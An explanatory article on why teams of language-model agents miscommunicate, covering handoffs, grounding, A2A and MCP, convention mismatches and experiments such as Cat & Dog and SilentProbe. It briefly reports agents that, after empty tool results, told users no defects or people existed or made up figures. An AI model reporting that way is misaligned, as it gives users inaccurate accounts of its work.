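# Miscommunication in teams of language-model agents, and how to test whether a protocol reduces it

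## Agents, handoffs and protocols

A language-model agent is a large language model with its own instructions, its own working text (its context) and a set of tools, such as a search engine or a booking system. It acts over several steps instead of answering once. Developers often run several agents as a team, in which one plans and others search, write code or place orders. The agents send each other text and data. Sometimes the receiving agent misunderstands a message, or acts without a fact that the sender had. Engineers try to prevent this with coordination protocols, which are rules for what agents send each other, in what form and order, and what the receiver must do with it. A protocol may be a published standard or a one-line instruction in the receiver's prompt to restate an order before carrying it out.

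Work is sometimes divided among agents because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* that these windows cannot grow indefinitely, so tasks beyond a certain complexity need several agents. Work is also divided because agents belong to different products and companies, and a larger context window would not change that. For example, Celia, the assistant in Huawei's operating system, hands long-running tasks to agents inside individual apps, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). The same announcement reports that engineers in supply chain and finance found that agents built on different frameworks could not hand work to each other without custom code for each pairing. The context limit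 is a weaker reason to divide work, because when one agent can hold all the material, splitting the task adds exchanges that a single agent would not need.

### One handoff, step by step

In a handoff, one agent, the sender, passes work or information to another, the receiver. In an invented example, a clinic's purchasing agent has to arrange cold storage for a vaccine delivery, and a warehouse's booking agent will reserve the space.

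The purchasing agent starts with its own context. It has read the supplier's contract and an email thread, so it has the facts: the vaccine must stay below 8 °C and must not freeze, the delivery comes to 40 boxes, and the storage has to be ready on 3 April. From this it writes the handoff artifact, which is the message, summary, plan or record that the receiver gets in place of the sender's full context. Here the artifact is a few lines of JSON, a common text format made of named fields and values:

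```json
{
  "task": "reserve_cold_storage",
  "max_temp": 8,
  "quantity": 40,
  "ready_by": "03/04/2027"
}
```

The booking agent works for an American warehouse whose records use degrees Fahrenheit, count in pallets and put the month first, and it reads these lines the same way. It reserves 40 pallet positions from 4 March in a freezer held below 8 °F (about −13 °C), and the vaccine freezes. The two agents agree on every field name and every value has the right type, so no software raises an error. A misreading that raises no error, so that work continues on a wrong basis, is a silent failure.

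The temperature, quantity and date in that message each had two possible readings, and the instruction not to freeze the vaccine was missing from the artifact. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, argue that some information is inevitably lost when agents communicate this way. A model's internal state is a point in a high-dimensional space, and different states can produce the same sentence, so a receiver cannot recover the exact state from the sentence. That is probably true, but most tasks don't require the receiver to recover it. The booking agent needed only a unit, a date format and one prohibition from the purchasing agent, all of which plain English can express.

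Miscommunication is a gap between what the sender's information requires and what the receiver acts on. This definition excludes three failures that look similar from outside. If a contract misprints a temperature limit as 18 °C, the sender passes that on, and the warehouse provides 18 °C, the communication worked but the sender was wrong. If a server drops the message, the receiver has nothing to misread, and resending it fixes the problem. Finally, a receiver may have everything it needs and reason badly. An experimenter can identify this case by giving the receiver the sender's full context and checking whether it makes the same mistake.

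The gap can also exist without causing harm. If the warehouse had rented out only whole rooms, confusing 40 boxes with 40 pallets might have led to the same booking. Endpoint success (a correct final action or answer, whatever happened in the messages) is therefore not enough on its own to count miscommunications.

### Common ground

People have the same problem in conversation, and a routine for dealing with it. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described it in *Grounding in Communication* (1991). Common ground is what both parties know and can rely on the other knowing, and grounding is the work of building it. In their account, a contribution to a conversation has two parts. The speaker presents an utterance, and the listener accepts it by giving some evidence of having understood, such as an "uh huh", continued attention, or a next turn that fits what the speaker meant.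 If the evidence is missing or suggests a misunderstanding, they repair the exchange: the listener asks a question or the speaker tries again. They can stop once both believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand, which is why people will repeat a phone number back digit by digit but not a remark about the weather.

In the warehouse case, the JSON message was a presentation, and nothing followed it. Suppose the booking agent had replied "Understood, reserving 40 units below 8 degrees." That reply fits both readings, so it would have been almost no evidence that the agent had understood the message. "Reserving freezer space below 8 °F from 4 March" would have shown how the booking agent had read the temperature and the date. If the purchasing agent had checked that reply against the contract, repair could have begun before anyone moved a box. A rule that requires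 acknowledgements may therefore add a message to every handoff without adding any grounding.

Agents also share less context than their fluency suggests. Two copies of the same model share what they learned in training, but not what each has read separately since. The purchasing agent could not see the warehouse's records, so it had no particular reason to treat "8" as ambiguous.

### Delivery, format and meaning

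*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) divides agent protocols into communication (delivery), syntactic (format) and semantic (meaning) layers. The delivery layer transmits the bytes complete and in order. The format layer fixes the fields, data types and error codes so that the receiver's software can parse the message. The meaning layer requires both sides to understand the contents in the same way. A lost message usually causes a timeout and a malformed one a validation error, but a misunderstood message looks like success unless somebody has built a check for it.

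Fleming and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends another a well-formed request to book a flight to New York next Tuesday. The receiving agent can parse the request but can't tell which airport the sender means. It can guess, and perhaps book the wrong flight. It can ask, which takes another full run of the model for each turn of the discussion. Or it can refuse the request as too vague.

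Designers can build part of a message's meaning into its format. If the warehouse message had a field called `max_temp_celsius`, the temperature's unit would be clear, and if dates had to run year, month, day, a validator would reject "03/04/2027". This takes little effort and is often worth doing, but a validator cannot detect a Fahrenheit figure in the Celsius field when the number is plausible in both units. It also cannot detect that a prohibition on freezing is missing if nobody defined a field for one.

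Miscommunication between software agents is older than language models. KQML, a language for messages between such agents, appeared in the mid-1990s. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), which began work in 1996, followed with its own Agent Communication Language. FIPA's language drew on the philosophy of speech acts, so each message had a type, such as request, statement of fact or proposal, with formal preconditions and intended effects. A message could also include an "ontology" parameter naming the vocabulary used in its contents. As Fleming and colleagues point out, that parameter was only a label. If the receiver did not already have the same vocabulary, FIPA offered no procedure for matching the two. In *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025) report that even standard-compliant agents in Agentcities, an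 experiment in connecting such systems, needed side agreements before they could work together. They attribute FIPA's failure to spread on the open web to its complexity and its poor fit with simple, stateless web services.

### What A2A and MCP standardise

Two current standards are Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent delegate work to another, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to a tool or data source. Systems often use both, with an agent accepting a task over A2A and then calling its tools over MCP to complete it.

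According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), Google launched A2A in April 2025, and version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026. That still appears to be the working version, since MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) list 1.0.0 as the target of a connector released on 2 November. Ghumare reduces the standard to four objects. An Agent Card describes what an agent can do and how to reach it. A Task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, such as working, completed or failed. A Message carries text, files or structured data. An Artifact is what the task produced, which is narrower than the handoff artifact defined above because it excludes the request. The protocol treats the remote agent as opaque, so the client sees none of its tools, memory or plans.

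The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets an agent send a message asking for clarification before it starts a task, or put a running task into an "input required" state until the client answers. The model, or the developer who wrote its instructions, still decides whether a request is unclear enough to ask about. A structured part of a message can also hold any JSON value, so the protocol would accept the warehouse message unchanged. The "submitted" state records that the agent has acknowledged a task, which in Clark and Brennan's terms is evidence of delivery but hardly any evidence of understanding.

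The same specification allows information to be lost in a handoff in two ways. First, clients may miss status messages if their connection drops, and the specification forbids treating messages as a reliable channel for critical information. A late warning such as "do not freeze" could therefore be lost while the task continues. Second, developers can define extensions that add strictly typed data to a message, such as coordinates for a location. An agent that doesn't support the requested version of an extension should ignore it and proceed, unless the agent's own card marks the extension as required, so the added data can be lost without an error.

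The current revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) went live on 28 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Its change log (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists the removal of the opening handshake and protocol-level sessions. Each request now carries its own version and capability data. The protocol itself keeps no memory shared by client and server, so a server that needs to connect one call to the next issues an explicit handle, which the client passes back as an ordinary argument.

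A tool in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that formally states which inputs the tool accepts. The specification's example is a weather tool with one input, "location", which must be a string and is described as a city name or zip code. "Springfield" satisfies that schema, but the model has to determine which Springfield the caller means.

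Yuan and colleagues compared the specifications of 18 protocols and found that nearly all had solid support for delivery and format but thin support for meaning. They credited A2A with explicit support for clarification and shared context, and MCP with little or none. This seems somewhat harsh on MCP, because in the July revision a server can answer a call with a result of type "input required" that lists what it still needs, and the client then repeats the call with the answers. Earlier revisions let servers send such requests to the client by another route. The assessment is perhaps too generous to A2A on shared context, since its context identifier groups related tasks and messages but each agent still decides what to remember from them. Both standards give agents a way to ask questions, but this is no evidence that an agent will ask when it should.

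### The price of a protocol

Whoever builds the team of agents must therefore close the gap at the layer of meaning, and every method of doing so adds overhead, which is the extra tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), model calls, time and money that a protocol uses. Restating an order adds a message and asking a question adds a round trip, even on the many occasions when the receiver had already understood.

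Fleming and colleagues found that extra messages improved accuracy in some cases but not others. In their protocol, the model checks a request against a list of possible readings and sends a query if the request is ambiguous. On a sample of 300 general-knowledge questions, Claude Sonnet got 33% of the ambiguous ones right by guessing and 51% with the protocol, which took two model calls instead of one. When the researchers kept the query and reply but removed the list, accuracy fell to 35%, and the model made two calls on the clear questions as well. On flight bookings, where the ambiguity was mostly a missing airline preference, the model got 72% of the ambiguous requests right with or without the list, and none by guessing. The replies came from a scripted responder that always had the right answer, so a real team of agents would probably gain less. The researchers ran each version only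 once.

The same exchange of messages was thus nearly useless in one setting and decisive in another, and no one could have predicted which from the protocol's description. Anyone who adopts a protocol has to find out, for their own agents and tasks, whether it reduces failures enough to justify its overhead.

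## When agents use different terms or conventions

A convention is an arbitrary choice of name, unit, format or signal that works only if both sides make the same choice. The vaccine delivery would have worked in either Celsius or Fahrenheit if the clinic and the warehouse had used the same scale. A convention mismatch occurs when the sender and receiver interpret the same term, unit, field or signal differently. Each agent may follow its own rules perfectly, so a developer who tests the agents one at a time will not find the problem.

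### Five kinds of mismatch

Two organisations can agree on a message schema and still disagree about what its fields mean. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives "deadline" and "authorised" as examples. A deadline might be the day a supplier ships the goods or the day they arrive. Identifiers have the same problem. In *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026), a study of AI agents in manufacturing, station "S4" is the bonding station in an aerospace plant and the tablet press in a pharmaceutical one. If an agent carried a question about S4 from one plant to the other, the lookup would succeed but return the wrong station.

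Agents may use different names for the same thing. Chethan found that tools on a multi-agent platform accepted any text as a machine's identifier, so agents could call the same machine "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area", only one of which matched the official list. The paper also describes a temperature sensor on a soldering line that process engineers call TT-4201, but which appears as %IW64 in the controller program and ReflowZone4 in the production system. An agent with data under all three names treats them as three sensors. *AgentAsk* (2025), a study of errors at handoffs, uses "referential drift" for cases where agents pass on names or record keys without specifying what they refer to, so later steps link them to different things.

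**Different units or formats.** Agents in *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in several languages, sometimes wrote dates in American order in an Italian task, or used a decimal point where the local convention was a comma. The wrong separator can change the quantity a reader understands, because "1.250" means one and a quarter in Britain but one thousand two hundred and fifty in Italy.

Agents can miscommunicate when they use different versions of a shared definition. Chethan's platform did not ensure that all agents used the same version of the station list. If version 2 had inserted a new station after S3, an agent using version 1 and an agent using version 2 could look up "S4" in the official list and get different machines.

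Agents can interpret the same arbitrary signal differently. *Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026) presents a bomb-defusal game for three agents, one deaf, one mute and one blind. The mute agent holds the manual but can communicate only with hand emoji. In the paper's opening example, it makes a gesture for "wire 3", the deaf agent reads it as "yes", and the bomb goes off.

The right check depends on the type of mismatch. A lookup table can connect two names for one machine, and a version number in each message will show when an agent is using an outdated list. But software that compares terms or checks message format won't detect that two agents mean different things by "authorised".

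### Why language models hide a mismatch

Conventional software often stops when it receives unexpected input, which helps developers find the fault. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, analysed 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects and traced 28.0% of them to data that did not match the expected schema. In one case, the program crashed because a function returned nothing where the next step expected a pair of values.

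A language model given an unfamiliar term usually assumes the most plausible meaning and continues. This is often useful, since a model can work out that "vice president" and "vp" are the same rank, whereas a strict parser would reject one of them. But a wrong guess looks the same as a correct one afterwards.

Chethan describes a wrong guess that went unnoticed. A user asked an agent about defects at the bonding station, and the agent queried the database for "BOND-1", a name that did not exist. The query returned no rows. The agent took this to mean there were no defects and reported excellent quality, although the station had the highest rate of defect reports on its line that week.

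Chethan measured how often this happens by putting 72 ordinary questions to an agent running Qwen3-32B, across six simulated industries. The agent invented an identifier in 31 cases (43%) when the tools accepted any text, and in none when the tools listed the valid identifiers. The paper is inconsistent about how many of the invented identifiers led to empty results, and Chethan tested only one model, but the difference is too large for either problem to matter much. The list also included other information about each station, but Chethan acknowledges that the plain list would probably have removed most of the errors by itself.

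A message can parse and still be wrong. *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026) compares formats for recording a customer's order with small models. Output in JSON and in a format called EXR almost always parsed, so nearly all the errors were silent, meaning that the parser didn't catch them. A format called WORDS failed to parse more often, but with a small Qwen model it produced silent errors on 4.5% of orders, against 10.3% for EXR. A low rate of parsing errors is therefore weak evidence that messages mean what the sender intended, and a format that fails to parse more often may be safer.

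### A game with no shared convention

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests a range of current models on a game called Cat & Dog, the simplest experiment on mismatched signals. In zero-shot coordination, independently developed agents must work together without having communicated or practised beforehand.

In a two-player game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, who is behind a wall, tries to guess which it is. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, neither of which gains or loses points. She can also remove the wall, which loses 5 points but lets Bob see the animal, or end the game, which earns 1 point. If she doesn't end the game, Bob can guess, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess, which earns half a point. The players share the score.

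Light on could mean cat or dog, and either convention would earn the full 10 points if both players used it. Let *p* be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intends. If he always guesses, signalling is worth

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10.

If Alice knows nothing about Bob's convention, *p* is one half and signalling has an expected value of 0. Removing the wall earns 10 − 5 = 5 for certain. Signalling is better only if 20*p* − 10 is more than 5, so Alice must be more than 75% sure that Bob shares her convention.

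The same calculation applies to a handoff. Suppose an agent's reading of a message is correct with probability *p*, a correct action gains *G*, a wrong one loses *L*, and a check that always settles the meaning uses resources worth *c*. Checking is then worthwhile when (1 − *p*)(*G* + *L*) is greater than *c*. A slightly doubtful reading is worth checking if a mistake would ruin a vaccine delivery, but usually not if it would misplace a comma. In practice, the difficulty is estimating *p*, which the models in this study did badly.

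In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either convention, then settled on turning the light on for a cat because an action "usually" maps to the first option. GPT-5.2 concluded that the "natural convention" was to turn the light on for a dog. It guessed dog, and they lost 10 points.

Hayler and colleagues also prompted each model 100 times from the same position to see what it tended to do as Alice. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking consistently turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so the light carried no information about the animal. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played best. They nearly always removed the wall, and as Bob they declined to guess from the light.

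### Self-play and cross-play

An agent works with a copy of itself in self-play and with an independently produced partner in cross-play. An agent that scores well in self-play but badly in cross-play has probably relied on a private convention.

The gap was largest when Hayler and colleagues asked models to write a program that played both roles, Alice and Bob. Programs from five models averaged 9.75 points out of 10 when paired with themselves. When the researchers paired programs from different models, the average fell to −0.51, lower than the score for ending the game at once.

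The programs often failed because their authors had used sensible but conflicting rules. Many matched animals to signals by putting each pair in order, but the order varied. Some put cat before dog and "on" before "off", so cat went with light on. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which matched cat with light off. Even alphabetical order depends on language, because in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

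Models that chose their moves turn by turn sometimes failed to coordinate even with copies of themselves. In self-play, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 and failed in 53% of games, while GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50 and failed in 9%. Gemini 3 Pro coordinated with itself because it always used "light on" to mean "cat". A developer who tested only that pairing would have concluded that the signal worked.

Developers can't assume that a stronger model or a larger reasoning budget will prevent this kind of failure. Among newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in only 6% of trials at low reasoning effort and 11% at high effort, far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5 went from 0% at low effort to 74% at high effort, and Grok 4.5 from 26% to 49%. But more reasoning lowered the smaller GPT-5 mini's average score from 3.23 to 0.86, as the model more often assumed a shared convention that did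 not exist.

### What shared principles change

Hayler and colleagues then gave both players the same short set of principles, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. Under these principles, agents should avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention, and can test for this by asking whether a different, equivalent convention could replace the one in use. The principles did not mention cats, dogs or lights.

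In Cat & Dog, four recent models given the principles scored exactly 5 in every game, across all sixteen pairings of them as Alice and Bob. Without the principles, the same pairings averaged about 3.3. That average is rough because each pairing played only five games, but the uniform 5 is convincing. Worked examples of good play in other games were much less reliable than the principles. For programs, the principles raised the average cross-play score from −0.51 to 4.46.

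However, the agents had stopped using a convention rather than learned to agree on one, and they did worse in some games as a result. In a ten-round version of the game, players can establish a convention early and benefit from it later. Without the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.80 points in self-play and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.71, but with them both models took the safe option in every round and scored 50. In another game, where two players must take turns to cross a fragile bridge, Grok's failure rate rose from 14% to 30% as each player waited for the other. Across nine games, the principles reduced failures in six for Grok and in five for GPT-5.2.

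A rule against unsupported conventions therefore suits agents that work together only once, or whose mistakes would have serious consequences. Agents that work together repeatedly would do better to agree on a convention and write it down.

Real agents can usually state a convention in a message. Cat & Dog forbids this, so its failure rates do not predict how often agents will misread ordinary messages. They show how models behave when nobody has stated the convention and asking is impossible or difficult. Conventions also go unstated in ordinary work whenever an agent fills in a field without seeing any reason to ask about it.

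### Vocabularies that only one side knows

In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent requests to commercial application programming interfaces (APIs) from 27 vendors to find out what happens when a caller uses a reasonable word that the vendor doesn't. An API is the set of requests that a piece of software accepts from other programs.

On one people-search service, a search for seniority "vp" at companies with "51,200" employees (the vendor's way of writing 51 to 200) returned 28,417 people. Replacing "vp" with "vice_president" returned none. Writing the range as "51-200" returned 160,884, the same number as leaving out the company size, so the server had evidently ignored the filter. All the requests returned a success code and no error.

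To detect such cases, the researchers made three kinds of request for each parameter: one without it, one with a valid value, and one with a plausible variant such as a synonym or a different date format. They compared the number of results and the first few records. If the variant gave the same results as the valid value, the server had processed it correctly. If it gave the same results as no value at all, the server had silently dropped it. It was also a silent failure if the variant returned nothing when the valid value had returned records. The researchers repeated the basic request to see how much results changed by chance, and excluded parameters whose valid value made no difference.

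The outcome depended on where the vendor had stated the rule. When the schema contained the constraint in a form that software could check, all 111 misunderstood variants produced an explicit error. When only the written description contained it, 44 of 61 failed silently. The first result is not very surprising, because 110 of the 111 errors came from a validator in front of the vendors' servers that checks requests against the schema. The 44 silent failures are more informative, because those requests passed the same validator and went wrong afterwards.

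Li, Guo and colleagues next gave ordinary search tasks to twelve models. The description of the department parameter, "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'", gave only one of the eighteen accepted terms. The models chose an unaccepted term in all 88 attempts. For two parameters whose descriptions listed every accepted term, they failed in 9 of 178 attempts. Moving the department terms into the schema as a list of permitted values reduced the failures to 0 of 89.

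After a silent failure, the models rarely recovered. The researchers counted a retry with a different value as noticing the failure. Only 11 of the 94 runs that ended with an empty result (12%) included such a retry, and none of the retries succeeded. Some models searching for information security staff tried "security" and then "cybersecurity", but the accepted term was "it". In 41% of the runs the model told the user that no such people existed, and in 12% it made up a figure.

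Two further services produced no empty results. One had an unstated requirement for two-letter language codes, and every model supplied "en" or "fr" because these codes are a public standard. An unstated convention therefore causes problems mainly when the other agent can't guess it.

The other service described the options for a car's condition as "used or new", though it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models requested "used" in all 23 attempts and got a plausible list of the wrong cars. The researchers call this a semantic downgrade, in which the caller weakens the request to fit the terms it has been shown. The researchers' own comparison of results could not detect the error, because the request was valid and the server behaved as described. Only someone who knew the original task could tell that the answer was wrong.

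The authors work with the company that runs the validator, and that company has an interest in the finding that validation helps. They disclose this and have published the records of individual requests. They also audited 2,501 public API descriptions from outside the company and found that 40.1% left at least one rule out of the schema and stated it only in prose.

### From an API to a second agent

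All of this concerns an agent and an API, and only part of it applies to two agents. The sender's problem is much the same, because an agent that has never seen the receiver's vocabulary must guess at it, whether the receiver is a database or another model. A list of permitted values should help in both cases, as long as the message has a field for the term.

Unlike an API, an agent that receives "vice_president" can probably work out that its own records say "vp", and it can also ask, so there should be fewer empty results. But it may misinterpret a term for which an API would have returned nothing, and an empty result is at least a reason to suspect a problem. The figure of 44 in 61 is therefore not an estimate of how often agents misread each other, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

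A list of permitted values also can't stop agents from using the same word with different meanings. If two companies' agents may send only "authorised" or "not authorised", both will send valid messages, but they may still disagree about who has to approve an order for it to count as authorised. They need a shared definition and a way to check that each side applies it.

### Do similar models already share a vocabulary?

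Most of this trouble may come from pairing agents built on different models. Agents built on the same model learned language from the same data, so they should use words in the same way. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. It examined failed debates between agents and found fewer communication failures in teams that used one model than in mixed teams, though the single-model teams were worse at recovering from mistakes.

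Different models make different choices. In *Quantifying Divergence in Inter-LLM Communication Through API Retrieval and Ranking*, Al-Masri (2026) asked five families of models to list the ten best APIs for each of fifteen tasks. Two models' lists had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.36, or about five shared entries in ten. This is only indirect evidence of miscommunication, since two agents can prefer different services and still understand each other.

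*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses a better test, a reference game in which two players see the same board of 20 abstract shapes. One player describes a marked shape and the other has to identify it, and the same shapes come up again over many rounds. People start with long descriptions and shorten them as they agree on names, until "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" becomes "the dinosaur". Psychologists call such an agreement a conceptual pact. It is specific to the pair, so a newcomer would not know it.

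The researchers compared 42 human pairs with 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents and measured how often partners used the same words. Any two speakers describing the same shape will have some words in common, so the researchers built a baseline of pseudo-dyads, artificial pairs that each combine a round from one real pair with a round from another. The rounds are matched so that both describe the same shape at about the same stage of the game. Both speakers therefore have experience with the shape, but none with each other. If partners share words because they have agreed on them, the overlap should be lower in the pseudo-dyads than in the real pairs.

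In real human conversations, about one turn in five contained a term that the partners shared. The odds of such a turn were nearly seven times higher than in pseudo-dyads, which are artificial pairs of speakers who had not talked to each other. The agents used common terms about as often whether or not they had talked, with an average share of turns of 0.979 in real pairs and 0.982 in pseudo-dyads.

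This partly supports the objection. Two copies of GPT-5 described a shape in similar terms without negotiating, and they identified the right one in 95% of rounds. But their descriptions were long, at about 59 tokens per turn compared with about 7 for people, and did not get shorter over time. Descriptions that long almost inevitably share some words, so the measure could hardly have detected a pact. The study also used only one model and one sequence of boards, and its instructions did not reward brevity.

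The task also suited a shared vocabulary because both agents could see the shape and ordinary words could describe it. Training cannot supply a name that somebody made up for one factory, such as "S4", or settle which of two equally good signals to use. Hayler and colleagues tested the second case by telling models that their partner in Cat & Dog was an identical copy. This should have helped if each model consistently treated the same convention as the natural one. Instead, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and turned on the light whichever animal it saw. Programs that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote on separate occasions averaged −7.50 when paired with each other, though from only three pairings.

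Sharing a model therefore helps agents with ordinary language but does little for local names and arbitrary signals. The pseudo-dyad result also matters for evaluating protocols. Agents that repeat each other's words may not have established any shared convention, so an evaluation needs to compare them with pairs that never talked.

### Measured rates and case reports

The clearest count is for mismatched formats. *WorldBench* examines 400 failed runs and attributes 15.2% of them to values written in the conventions of the wrong place. The share of failures was 6.8% in English settings, 21.4% in other languages and 26.9% in Chinese. These mismatches were between an agent and its task, not between two agents.

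Pitre and colleagues looked at misunderstandings between agents in general and found an "interpretation mismatch between agents" in 98 of 3,211 failed debates, or about 3%. The rate is probably higher in teams that divide up work, because agents in a debate all start with the same question in the same words, and none has to act on another's orders.

At the other extreme, Li, An and Du attributed about 60% of 771 lost bomb-defusal games to communication, although all three agents in each team used the same model. That 60% includes games in which agents had no shared code or misread one, but also games in which an agent sent information to the wrong teammate or the exchange took too many rounds. Mismatched signals therefore caused at most about 60% of the losses, in a game designed to make communication hard.

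*SilentProbe* and Chethan's experiment also report measured rates for unknown vocabularies and identifiers, but both concern agents calling tools. *AgentAsk* classifies 824 errors in handoffs between agents, and one of its categories, referential drift, covers agents using different names for the same thing. This shows that the problem recurs, but a share of errors is not the probability that a given handoff will fail.

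The evidence that agents use one word with two meanings, or different versions of a shared definition, consists of illustrations and case reports. Reid and colleagues give "deadline" and "authorised" as examples of what can happen, and Chethan observed the mixed names and unsynchronised versions on one platform but didn't count them. Shah and colleagues traced 21.9% of their software faults to dependency drift, but that concerns changes in software libraries, not two agents' definitions of a term. These two mismatches are also the hardest to see in a transcript because every message looks normal, so an experimenter who wants to know whether a protocol prevents them will probably have to introduce them deliberately.

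## When a handoff drops or weakens information

Two agents can agree on every term and unit and still fail because the handoff artifact lacks something the receiver needs. In the vaccine example, agreeing on Celsius would have cleared up the confusion over the temperature limit, but the warehouse still would not have known that the boxes must not freeze.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) sets out three requirements for a message to work. The message format must be able to hold the information the decision depends on (sufficiency). The sender must pick out the relevant facts and send them (selection). The receiver must read them correctly and draw the right conclusion (utilization). A failure at any of these can produce the same wrong answer. A tester needs to know which one failed, because a richer message format won't help an agent that already has the facts and misuses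 them.

### What a format can carry

Suppose one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which connector arrived. Each connector is one of two equally likely types, and the type ordered is independent of the type that arrived. If a coordinator asks each agent how probable it is that the two match, each will honestly answer 50%, whichever connector it has seen. The coordinator learns nothing because it receives the same two numbers in every case. If the agents send the connector types instead, the coordinator can tell whether they match.

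Chu and Shen measure the gap with logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what actually happened. A forecast that was certain and right has a loss of 0, and a 50% forecast has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Let *R*(*Z*) be the lowest expected loss that anyone could achieve from information *Z*, together with whatever all the agents already share. The reporting loss is then

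Δ = *R*(the agents' exact probabilities) − *R*(all their private evidence).

For the connectors, the loss is 0.69 − 0, so the reports lose all the available information. The definition assumes that every agent reports its probability perfectly, so a better model or prompt cannot reduce the loss.

Agents sometimes need to report only probabilities. In another of the study's tasks, three agents each have a private sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all of them see the result of a shared inspection that is right 75% of the time. Before any evidence, the machine is as likely to be faulty as not. If the inspection and all three sensors indicate a fault, each agent combines the inspection (odds of 3 to 1) with its own sensor (7 to 3) and reports odds of 7 to 1. Multiplying the three reports gives 343 to 1, which counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice removes the extra counts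 and leaves the correct odds, about 38 to 1. The sensors' errors are independent of each other, so this correction is exact and the reporting loss is zero.

The same correction cannot fix the errors in the connector task. In a version with added capacity and temperature requirements, combining probabilities gave the right answer for 44 of 60 orders, while forwarding the specifications gave it for all 60. The two Qwen models tested had reported their probabilities exactly, so the format caused the errors. In nine further settings with different reporting losses, the measured penalty for the larger Qwen model was within 0.020 nats of the calculated one.

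This very close match suggests that a designer could sometimes reject a format before running any agents. The calculation needs known probabilities, which real tasks rarely have. Without them, the designer can do a rougher check by looking for two situations that require different actions but would produce identical messages. If any such pair exists, the format is not sufficient.

### When asking first helps

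Chu and Shen used a lookup task to study selection. One agent has a table that lists, for each of 16 or 64 error codes, whether the machine needs service. Another agent knows which code has come up. If the table holder has to write first, it must send enough to answer a question about any code. If the other agent asks first, it needs only six bits to name one of 64 codes, and the table holder needs only one bit to answer.

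With a limit of 64 delivered tokens, asking first gave the right answer in 100 of 100 cases, and a one-shot message gave it in 74. The one-shot sender was a fixed program that sent seven rows of the table, as many as would fit. These included the needed row in 29 cases, and in the others the final reader had to guess. When language models chose the rows, they sent fewer than would fit, and the needed row arrived in 10 cases with the smaller Qwen model and 19 with the larger.

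Asking first also adds an exchange, which might help for reasons unrelated to selection. The researchers therefore ran the same tables with the code visible to everyone and calculated a difference between two differences. For a token limit *b*, and with *R* now the loss each protocol actually had,

*D*(*b*) = [*R*(one-shot, private code) − *R*(ask first, private code)] − [*R*(one-shot, public code) − *R*(ask first, public code)].

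A positive *D* means that asking first helps more when the table holder does not know the code. For the larger Qwen model, *D*(64) was 0.484 nats (95% confidence interval 0.421 to 0.548). This control is weaker than it looks, because with a public code the one-shot message was already right in all 100 cases, so an extra exchange could not improve accuracy. The audit of which rows arrived is better evidence that selection was the problem.

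Asking first had an advantage only because the messages were wordy. Each row was written as "E017=1", so a full 64-row table took 460 tokens. A program can instead write the table as hexadecimal digits in an agreed order, with each digit covering four rows. The whole table and the query then took 28 to 33 tokens, and both one-shot messages and asking first were right in all 50 sampled cases. A test of a protocol that adds questions should therefore compare it with a well-designed single message. Otherwise, the test may only show that the old message was wasteful.

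Compact messages can be harder to read. A table of 1,024 rows fits into 256 tokens in compact form, but the larger Qwen model answered only 22 of 25 questions from it correctly. The message contained all the needed information, so this was a failure of utilization. With eight times as many tokens for reasoning, the model answered all 25 correctly.

Agents also have to carry out the protocol. A small Gemma model left out the query in 32 of 50 exchanges and got 35 answers right, slightly fewer than the 37 it got right with one-shot messages. The answer was correct in all 16 cases where both the query and the right row reached the final reader. In another protocol, agents took turns discussing the connector orders, and the token rules caused the omissions. The first speaker had a limit of 21 tokens and advice to send at most two facts, although its three relevant facts would have taken only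 19 tokens. Whenever the Qwen models answered wrongly in those discussions, a fact needed for the decision was missing.

In the lookup task, asking first delivered 28 tokens instead of 61, but it took three model calls instead of one. With the larger Qwen model, it used about 12,200 tokens of computation per case, compared with 4,700. Counting only the delivered tokens would have made it look as if asking first used less computation.

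These tasks are artificial and the models fairly small, but the scores are unusually trustworthy because Chu and Shen could calculate the right answer exactly instead of relying on an LLM judge.

### When a requirement becomes advice

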